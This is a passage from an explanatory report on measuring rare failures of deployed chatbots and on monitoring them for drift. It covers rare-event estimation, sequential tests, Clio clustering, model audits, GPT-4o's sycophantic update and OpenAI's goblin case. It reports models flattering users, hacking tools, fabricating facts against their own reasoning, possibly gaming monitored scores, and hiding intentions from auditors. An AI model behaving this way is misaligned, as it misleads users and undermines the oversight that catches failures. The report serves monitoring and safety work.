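3. They repeated the process with the longest 10% of the new replies, which raised the threshold to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243.
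4. In the last set, about 23.3% of replies reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is the product of these shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 23 per 100,000 prompts. Calculating it required 3,700 replies, and a simple random sample of that size would have contained about one such case.

The method needed between 200 and 3,700 replies per estimate and measured probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 across ten open-weight models, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its results agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared the two. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

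The procedure depends on a measure of severity that rises gradually. Reply length works well because a 2,000-token reply is closer to 6,000 tokens than a 500-token reply is. But an agent either deletes a customer's database or does not, and it is hard to tell which of many harmless actions came closer to deletion. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by guiding the search with a related condition, such as whether the agent issues any delete command, and counting only actual database deletions in the estimate.

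RareTrap's prompts are also random strings of tokens, unlike anything most users would write. Drawing these strings from a different source changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. To estimate a real failure rate, a developer would need a way to make small changes to real conversations while keeping them representative of traffic, which is much harder than generating random strings.

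### When the forecasts fail

#### Future queries may differ from past ones

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it, but they tested neither possibility.

A forecast can fail even when the queries keep coming from the same source. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 contains a jailbreak copied from a website. A test of 1,000 queries will probably include none of these, so the line will be fitted only to the other queries. A forecast for a million queries may then be far too low.

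Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such underestimates with real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

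This is worse than the 2025 results, where most of the errors were overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum show that chance error in the highest scores usually tilts the fitted line upwards, which would explain the earlier overestimates. Something must have outweighed this tendency on the real prompts. One plausible cause is that the WildChat prompts were more varied, since thousands of people wrote them, whereas Jones and colleagues' queries on each topic came from one model following one set of instructions. The newer result is probably the better guide for real deployment data.

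#### The tail may not be straight yet

The theory describes what happens as samples grow very large, and ten scores from a test of 1,000 may not be far enough into the tail. The forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than the line at the extreme, and too high if they level off. A developer with 100,000 scored queries can check by fitting the line to 1,000 of them and comparing it with the rest. This check is worthwhile, but it cannot detect a bend that begins at 1 in a million.

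Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 14 and 60 in their two main experiments. However, the model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In one experiment, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal a secret password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks, but any developer who used this method would need similar checks.

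#### Someone has to define the failure

All of these methods start with a rule for deciding whether a reply counts as a failure, or how severe it is, because an elicitation probability is defined only for a specified behaviour. Jones and colleagues used a target sentence or keyword, Angell and colleagues used a model as judge, and Eshra and colleagues used length and repetition.

The rule also has to be accurate, because importance sampling corrects for the altered model but not for the judge's mistakes. When a failure is rare, false alarms can make up most of the estimate, as they do when a grader reviews logs. False alarms may be much rarer for dangerous requests, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. They are a bigger concern for subtle failures such as flattery or concealed uncertainty.

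A broad rule might cover some failures that nobody has listed. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could define "buggy code" by asking another model whether the code contains bugs. Similarly, the developer could ask a judge whether a reasonable user would object to a reply. This would probably catch some new failures, but only those the judge recognises as objectionable, and a vague question is likely to produce more false alarms.

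### Which unanticipated risks this helps with

These methods are most useful for known types of failure that are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was common enough to measure that way. Dangerous instructions that appear once in ten million turns are a better candidate, since they are far too rare to measure with OpenAI's replays of past conversations. Forecast errors have been large so far, so a developer should treat a forecast as a reason to investigate or add safeguards, not as evidence that a model is safe.

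The forecast helps with a known failure in a new population or use only if the sample includes queries from that group. A developer that suspects a problem among, say, teenagers or users of a particular language can score their queries separately and fit a separate line. Live tracking would help with groups that nobody has thought of and that are missing from the sample, because their queries would enter the calculation as they arrived.

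The methods are almost no use for a failure type that nobody has named, because without a behaviour to score there is no trend to extrapolate. How common such a failure could be without anyone noticing depends on how reviewers search the logs.

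## Telling a real change from ordinary variation over time

A measured failure rate varies from week to week even if nothing has changed. If a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 turns and a developer grades 100,000 random turns a week, about one week in twenty will have fewer than 28 cases or more than 52. A developer who investigates every high week will mostly find chance variation, but ignoring all of them may mean missing the week when the model got worse.

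### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance. Inputs drift when students return in September and ask more homework questions. Outputs drift when replies get longer because the developer has edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The link between inputs and correct outputs can drift too. After a tax reform, a chatbot may repeat an answer that was correct a month earlier but is now wrong. Dolin and colleagues call a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift" and a change in the link alone "concept drift". They add that tests for one usually assume the other has stayed fixed, an assumption that is hard to verify.

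Many shifts are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then distorted the images, for example by blurring them, drawing zigzag lines across them or moving the digit off-centre. They tested whether the error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit consistently raised it that much, although to a human eye this is arguably the mildest of the distortions.

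The average failure rate can also stay the same while the rate rises sharply for some users. Suppose the rate is 40 per 100,000 turns for all users, then rises to 130 for a tenth of them and falls to 30 for the rest. The average is still 40 (0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 30), even though the rate for the smaller group has more than tripled.

### Comparing two periods

Three common tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution behave very differently when only the tail changes. Suppose a developer has graded 100,000 sessions from each of two periods, and the rate of severe sessions, which score 100 for harm, rises from 10 to 30 per 100,000.

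The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two periods using one number per session, such as a harm score. For every possible score, it calculates the share of sessions at or below that score in each period, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. Here the gap is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002, while a 5% test with samples of this size needs a gap of about 0.006. Even a rise to 500 severe sessions would not reach that threshold. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it would give the same result if the new severe sessions scored a million. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test when rare events matter, because it gives more weight to gaps near the ends of the distribution, but it also uses only the order of the scores.

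The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far scores move. It is the smallest average change in score that would turn one distribution into the other. Here, 20 extra sessions have moved by 100 points, so the distance is 20 × 100 / 100,000, or 0.02. This could well stand out, but the distance would be the same if every session had become 0.02 points worse. The distance also depends on the scores assigned to the severity levels. If severe sessions scored 5 instead of 100, it would be only 0.001, which ordinary variation among the mild scores could easily hide.

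A classifier two-sample test can use whole conversations instead of single scores. The developer mixes records from both periods, trains a classifier on some of them to predict which period each came from, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy clearly above 50% means that the periods differ. Reviewers can then read the records that the classifier assigned to a period with the most confidence, which may reveal a change nobody thought to measure. However, the classifier will also pick up harmless changes, such as a new topic in the news, and the test has little power to detect changes in the tail. If the extra severe sessions are the only change, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.01% of the time, and with 100,000 test records it would need about 50.3% accuracy to show that the periods differ.

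Counting the severe sessions works much better. If the rate had not changed, the chance that at least 30 of the 40 severe sessions would fall in the later period is about 1 in 900. Developers should therefore compare the number of severe cases directly for failures they already grade, and use the broader tests to look for changes that these counts would miss.

### The cost of looking every week

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a developer runs it every week for a year and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6. If the developer tests 20 failure types this way, the expected number rises to 52 a year.

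Waiting for more data and testing again causes a similar problem. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate behaved as intended when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 52 weekly tests gets a threshold of about 0.1%. This works, but the developer has to fix the number of tests in advance. It is also stricter than necessary when successive tests share most of their data, so real changes take longer to detect.

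### Testing by betting

Sequential tests stay valid however often someone looks at the results. One way to build them is to bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose a chatbot ignores the format a user asked for in at most 10% of conversations, and the developer wants to know if this has stopped being true. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each conversation before seeing its grade:

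new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x − 0.1))

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 2, a failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the developer loses money on average. The wealth can grow steadily only if the rate is above 10%.

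| Conversation | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.8 | $0.80 |
| 2 | Failure | 2.8 | $2.24 |
| 3 | Success | 0.8 | $1.79 |
| 4 | Success | 0.8 | $1.43 |
| 5 | Failure | 2.8 | $4.01 |
| 6 | Success | 0.8 | $3.21 |
| 7 | Failure | 2.8 | $8.99 |
| 8 | Success | 0.8 | $7.19 |
| 9 | Failure | 2.8 | $20.14 |

A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth at any point an e-value.

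This freedom weakens the evidence. A test planned in advance for exactly nine conversations would give these results a p-value of 0.8%, which is stronger evidence than a wealth of just over $20. The size of the bet also matters, because with λ = 10 the first success would wipe out all the money. The developer can adjust λ along the way, using only earlier results.

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such tests into a monitoring procedure. Before release, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate. As graded data arrive after release, they calculate a lower bound on the error rate in use that is valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The developer can find the lower bound by betting against every possible error rate at the same time and ruling out each rate for which the wealth reaches the limit. This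 method assumes a constant error rate, so for gradual drift Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, on the average error rate since monitoring began.

An average over the whole period reacts slowly to late changes. If a failure rate stays at 40 per 100,000 for 50 weeks and then doubles, the average takes another 17 weeks to reach 50, even with perfect measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy that Gary Lorden analysed in 1971, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. With a new 5% test each week, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 weeks apart on average. To extend that to ten years, the developer would have to wait until one test's wealth reached about $520 before raising an alarm.

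### Monitoring with few or no labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure needs a correct answer or a reliable grade for each case, although these labels can arrive late. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that predicts how wrong the first one is. They use old labelled data to find a cut-off in these predictions that separates large errors from small ones reasonably well, then track the share of new cases above it. The second model can be poor, because it only has to rank most cases roughly correctly by size of error.

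They created about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with natural differences between states and years, their method detected only 48% of harmful shifts but almost never gave a false alarm. The method's guarantee assumes that small errors mistaken for large ones do not become more common after release. This assumption held only about half the time in their data, though the violations were usually small.

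*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method that uses disagreement between versions of a classifier as a warning sign.

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer gives a range of plausible outputs instead of one. Sampling from this range produces slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. On ordinary data held back from training, record how often each version disagrees with the main classifier, and keep the highest rate. Repeating this on many small samples shows how much disagreement is normal.
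3. After release, calculate the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which the classifier was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
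| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node images | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. A rival method, Detectron, did better on the first two datasets at 50 cases but needs the original training data after the model is released. A classifier two-sample test detected the change in the heart records 98% of the time with 50 cases, but the change in the photographs only 4% of the time. D3M also correctly raised few alarms on hospital records from several years in which the patients changed but the model's accuracy barely did.

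D3M works on classifiers with a fixed list of possible answers, so it would need substantial changes to monitor a chatbot's free text. More fundamentally, a method that uses only the inputs and the model can't detect when only the correct answers have changed. In the tax example, the questions and the chatbot are the same as before, so the method's output would be the same too unless someone gave it new information about what is now correct.

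In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a sequential test with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the machine labels are. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, with one correct label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. From step 200, they added questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the correct labels.

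That saves about 30 of 250 steps, a worthwhile but modest gain. The test allowed a fairly lenient 25% chance of a false alarm. Better machine labels helped more. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, compared with step 509 with the weakest grader. The gain would probably be much smaller for rare failures, as with prediction-powered inference in general.

### CENTRY: estimating a hidden level of risk

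CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's framework, treats risk as hidden and infers it from a stream of observations. Its inputs are everything the monitored system receives and does, plus a record of earlier interventions. It does not need access to the model's internals. It estimates three slowly changing risk levels, one each for the system's data, hardware and model, and a faster-changing state that represents the ordinary course of the interaction.

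Each cycle begins with a forecast of the next interaction. After the interaction, the framework calculates its surprise, −log(forecast probability). In Banerjee and Raju's example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant for doctors usually answers questions about drug combinations cautiously. A confident answer without sources has a forecast probability of 4%, so its surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. Surprise alone does not count as risk, because an unusual answer may be harmless. Harmful answers can also have low surprise if they are routine.

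The next step updates the hidden levels by Bayesian inference, which combines the previous estimate with the new evidence. In the example, the data-risk level now has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The risk rating is the probability that the level is above zero, which is 97.7%, well above the 30% limit. The prescribed response is to switch off an unreliable source and require two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. CENTRY then updates its model and uses it to forecast the level under this change. The new mean is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.4, and the forecast rating falls to about 2%.

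Banerjee and Raju prove limits on false alarms and delay, but under strong assumptions. If the estimated level follows a bell curve around its normal value, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most ½ × exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations. For d = 3, this is about 0.56%. Unlike the limit in a betting test, this limit applies to each check separately, so hourly checks could produce up to about 49 false alarms a year. The limit on delay leaves out the hardest part of detection, because it assumes that the shift and its size are known as soon as the shift happens.

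Nobody has yet tested CENTRY on a real system. It can separate the three risks only if each affects the system's behaviour differently. That seems doubtful for a chatbot, because poor data and a poor model can produce the same bad answer. For now, a developer would do better to use a sequential test on graded failures.

### Choosing a baseline when everything changes

All these methods compare current data with a baseline, and a deployed chatbot rarely stays the same long enough to provide a good one. The developer may replace the model, edit the system prompt and gain a million new users in the same month.

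A fixed baseline, such as the first month after release, reveals slow deterioration but also picks up every change in the users. A rolling baseline, such as the previous month, adapts to new users but can miss gradual change. For example, a failure rate that grows by 3% a month doubles in two years, although no single month looks unusual next to the one before. Using both baselines is sensible, as is adding a fixed ceiling for serious failures, which Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure also allows.

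Adjusting for the mix of uses helps separate a change in how people use the model from a change in the model itself. Suppose a failure occurs in 20 of every 100,000 coding turns and 120 of every 100,000 companionship turns. If companionship grows from 20% to 40% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 40 to 60 per 100,000, though the rate within each use hasn't changed. Recalculating the later rate with the original mix gives 40 again, so there is no sign that the model got worse. The developer should still report the unadjusted rate of 60, because people are experiencing 50% more failures per turn.

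This adjustment works only for groups that somebody has labelled. An experiment is more reliable. If the developer randomly keeps 5% of users on the old model for two weeks after a release, both groups experience the same season and news, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the new model. If the prompt changed too, testing the new prompt on the old model and the old prompt on the new model would separate the effects of the prompt and the model. The developer also has to use the same grader for both groups, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the model.

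### Delay against false alarms

A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. The next table shows roughly how many graded turns a betting test needs to detect a rise from a baseline rate of 40 per 100,000. Real tests would take longer, because the figures assume perfect grading, a change that is present from the start, and the best bet size for the new rate.

| New rate per 100,000 | 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
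|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1,550,000 | 2,380,000 | 3,570,000 |
| 60 | 69,000 | 106,000 | 160,000 |
| 80 | 19,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |

Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as many turns, while detecting a 10% rise instead of a doubling takes about 80 times as many. A developer monitoring many failure types can therefore set strict thresholds, but should decide early which small changes are not worth detecting.

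A developer could set a low threshold for having someone read 20 transcripts and a higher one for withdrawing the new model. Some monitors act within a single reply. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tracks a safety score as the model writes and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a set level. Software can then stop the reply or pass it to a stronger checker or a person.

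Even the best sequential test is too slow for rare and severe failures. If the baseline is 3 failures per 100,000 turns and the rate doubles, a test at the 5% level needs about 260,000 graded turns to detect the change, and those turns would contain around 15 failures. When one failure could mean a death, reviewers should investigate each one as it appears, whether or not the rate has changed.

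## Finding failure types that nobody listed

Graders count only the failures on their list, so a developer needs another way to find the rest. Anomaly detection software can help by learning what normal records look like and flagging those that differ. It needs no list of failures, but the developer has to choose a sample of normal behaviour. If the sample is the first month after release, the software will treat any failure present from the first day as normal. Most of the unusual conversations will also be harmless. Suppose a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 turns, and every case falls among the most unusual 1% of turns. In a million turns, reviewers would have to read 10,000 to find 30 failures. In practice they would find fewer, because many failures look ordinary. For example, a reply that flatters the user can look much like a polite one.

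Developers have had more success by grouping similar conversations and examining the groups, using models to read conversations and propose categories, and listening to people who complain.

### Clustering conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in how people use Claude, including risks that nobody had thought to look for.

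1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each question is called a facet. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster and repeats. For a large dataset, k can be many thousands.
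4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. The same model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.
6. The analyst explores the clusters on a map or tree and can colour them by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

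Clio has most clearly succeeded at finding misuse by groups of people. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader that scored one conversation at a time would have flagged none of them. The accounts turned out to be working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Anthropic also ran Clio when its list of risks was most likely to be incomplete, such as after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. The election search was less revealing because most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning work, which its rules already prohibited.

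Clusters can also show where existing graders fail. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. For example, the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text, a known failure type, when it appeared in translation requests. They also wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

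#### What the validation figures cover

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on real conversations and on synthetic ones whose topics they knew.

| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Conversations that did not clearly belong in their cluster | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% |
| Correct broad topic, ordinary subjects | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% |
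| Correct broad topic, concerning subjects | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% |

They attribute some of the drop for concerning subjects to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also lowered the quality of the synthetic conversations themselves.

These are good results for mapping known topics but weak evidence that Clio can find an unlisted failure. In the synthetic tests, Clio received the correct list of broad topics and only had to match its clusters to them. Each topic also had about a thousand conversations, whereas a new failure might appear ten times. When Clio had to create its own headings, the results looked mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technology troubleshooting.

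The choice of question is a bigger obstacle. If the facet is "what task did the user request?", a conversation with calculator hacking looks like any other request for a sum. The cases would be scattered across clusters about homework, budgets and cooking, so no cluster would reveal the failure. To find it, an analyst would have to ask about the model's behaviour instead of the user's request.

Questions about behaviour have their own problems. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research teams used Anthropic Insights, the current version of Clio, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Some questions that worked on the public WildChat dataset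 gave misleading results on Claude traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will name one each time, however minor. The cluster titles can then exaggerate the problem further, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to topics, since nobody validated them for questions about the model's behaviour.

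Cluster sizes are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, even though roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and clusters to understand what each category contains. For unlisted failures, clustering would come first. An analyst who notices a suspicious cluster can then write a definition of the failure and have a grader count how often it occurs in a fresh random sample.

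#### Privacy against rare failures

Clio protects privacy in several layers. The models leave private details out of their summaries, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final descriptions.

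Discarding small clusters also discards rare failures. If the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations and the sample contains 250,000, a failure that occurs in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 conversations will usually fall below the minimum, even if the algorithm groups every case perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes, so a small number of authorised staff can see small clusters that outside researchers cannot, and can trace results to individual accounts.

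The protections are not perfect either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio running on Claude models and could extract medical details from about 2% of their synthetic target conversations in a dataset of 100,000 conversations. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot and failed, although they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies. Larger minimums are sensible for data that anyone can download, but they will hide more of the small clusters in which a new failure might first appear.

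### Auditing by models

A model can also read conversations and report anything that seems wrong, without a fixed list of failures. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit of this kind, followed by steps to count how often a suspected failure occurs.

1. The audit searches the conversations for possible new types of misbehaviour.
2. A separate review, which follows rules set in advance, decides whether each proposed type is really new or fits an existing category.
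3. For each new type, the researchers write instructions for a grader.
4. The grader labels the whole sample, which gives the number of cases.

The later steps matter as much as the search. Without them, a developer may have notes about suspected bugs but no count of them, as happened with the coffee brand's ordering agent.

An audit can find failures that clustering by topic would scatter across clusters, because it looks at what the model did in each conversation. It also doesn't need a minimum cluster size. A developer still has to protect users' privacy while a model reads their conversations, and Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers and other identifying information first.

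So far, the evidence that audits work rests on detecting calculator hacking in hindsight. Williams and colleagues call this "limited positive evidence", which seems right. OpenAI also cautions that large-scale auditing will not catch every new failure.

The audit also targeted only new forms of misalignment, such as deception about tools, and not new kinds of prohibited content. Harms that develop over weeks, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, would be hard to find when conversations are audited one at a time.

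Some failures are visible only in the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. For instance, Williams and colleagues define fabricated facts as information that the model presents as true even though its reasoning indicates otherwise. An auditor who saw only the answer would find a confident statement and have to check it independently. The researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, which would make audits less sensitive even if the number of reported failures stayed the same.

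An auditor may also share the faults of the model it examines. If a developer trains both on similar feedback that rewards flattery, the auditor may rate a flattering reply as good. Using auditors from different developers would probably help, but it may not remove the problem because their training may also be similar.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who use a model every day sometimes notice a failure that no measure has detected. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

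The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), including those on behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

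Staff at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. However, no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so it still counts as an unanticipated risk.

The A/B test may even have made the failure look like an improvement. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training would have encouraged it, and flattery would have improved the test results. Measures that a developer also uses in training are therefore poorly suited to finding new failures.

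OpenAI then found and reversed the problem within about five days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete, and OpenAI monitors early use and feedback over the next two days |
| Sunday, April 27 | The problem is clear, and late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

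This was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed even in five days. The speed was partly due to the type of failure, since sycophancy affected the tone of ordinary conversations, where many people could notice it at once. A failure in 3 of every 100,000 turns would probably have produced a few complaints that nobody connected.

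Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers. The new tests will help if sycophancy returns, but acting on testers' impressions is more relevant to failures that nobody has listed. How useful that is depends on how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on this. A developer could measure it by recording testers' impressions before every release and checking them against what happened later.

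### Complaints about goblins

A newer case was mostly harmless but took much longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. The check showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%.

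This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the words became more common again with GPT-5.4. Most of the increase came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. A training reward for the Nerdy style had favoured replies that mentioned such creatures, and the model had begun mentioning them in other styles too. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

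OpenAI learned where to look from users' complaints, but the category it could count came from one researcher's hunch. A routine comparison of how often the model used each word before and after the release might have flagged "goblin" without the hunch. It would also have picked up many harmless changes, and it would help much less with sycophancy, which has no telltale word.

### How common a missed type could be

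If a search finds nothing new, a developer can estimate how common a missed failure could still be. Suppose a review finds every failure type that appears at least m times in N randomly sampled turns. A type that occurs at a given rate will appear λ = N × rate times on average. For a rare failure, the chance that it appears fewer than m times is almost exactly

chance of a miss = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

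The terms in the brackets correspond to 0, 1, 2, up to m − 1 appearances. With m = 10, a type expected to appear 10 times has a 46% chance of being missed. The chance falls to 7% for a type expected to appear 15 times and to 0.5% for one expected to appear 20 times.

The detection threshold is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen limit. Williams and colleagues, who fixed their rule before looking at the results, allowed a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold. They assumed that there were at most ten new types. The chance of missing at least one is no more than the sum of the ten separate chances, so they limited each to 0.5%. To meet that limit, a type must appear 20 times on average. N is about 700,000, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 turns.

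The next table shows how the threshold depends on the number of appearances the review needs, with the same sample and 5% limit.

| Appearances needed (m) | Average appearances at the threshold | Threshold per 100,000 turns | Cases in a billion turns at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 | 28,600 |
| 100 | 127.6 | 18.2 | 182,000 |

The threshold is not sharp. With m = 10, a type at half the threshold rate would still have a 54% chance of appearing at least ten times.

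The assumed number of new types has little effect on the threshold. Allowing for 100 types instead of ten raises it only from 2.86 to about 3.4, whereas a sample ten times as large would lower it from 2.86 to 0.29. The value of m also has a large effect, but it depends on how good the reviewers are, so a developer cannot simply choose a low one.

The calculation also assumes that the review never misses a type with at least m appearances. If an auditor recognises only one case in five and needs ten recognised cases before it reports a new type, the threshold rises fivefold, to about 14 per 100,000. Inconsistent descriptions also raise the threshold, because an auditor that describes the same failure in three different ways may record 20 cases without reaching ten under any one description.

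The other main assumption is that the sample is drawn at random from the traffic of interest. The threshold does not apply to conversations the developer excluded from sampling, or to a failure that began after the sampling period.

#### The rule of three

The same formula gives the rule of three, a well-known shortcut for a single failure type with no observed cases. With m = 1, the chance of a miss is e^(−λ), which is 5% when λ is about 3. So if N random turns contain no cases, the true rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 700,000 turns, the limit is 0.43 per 100,000, or about 4,300 cases in a billion turns.

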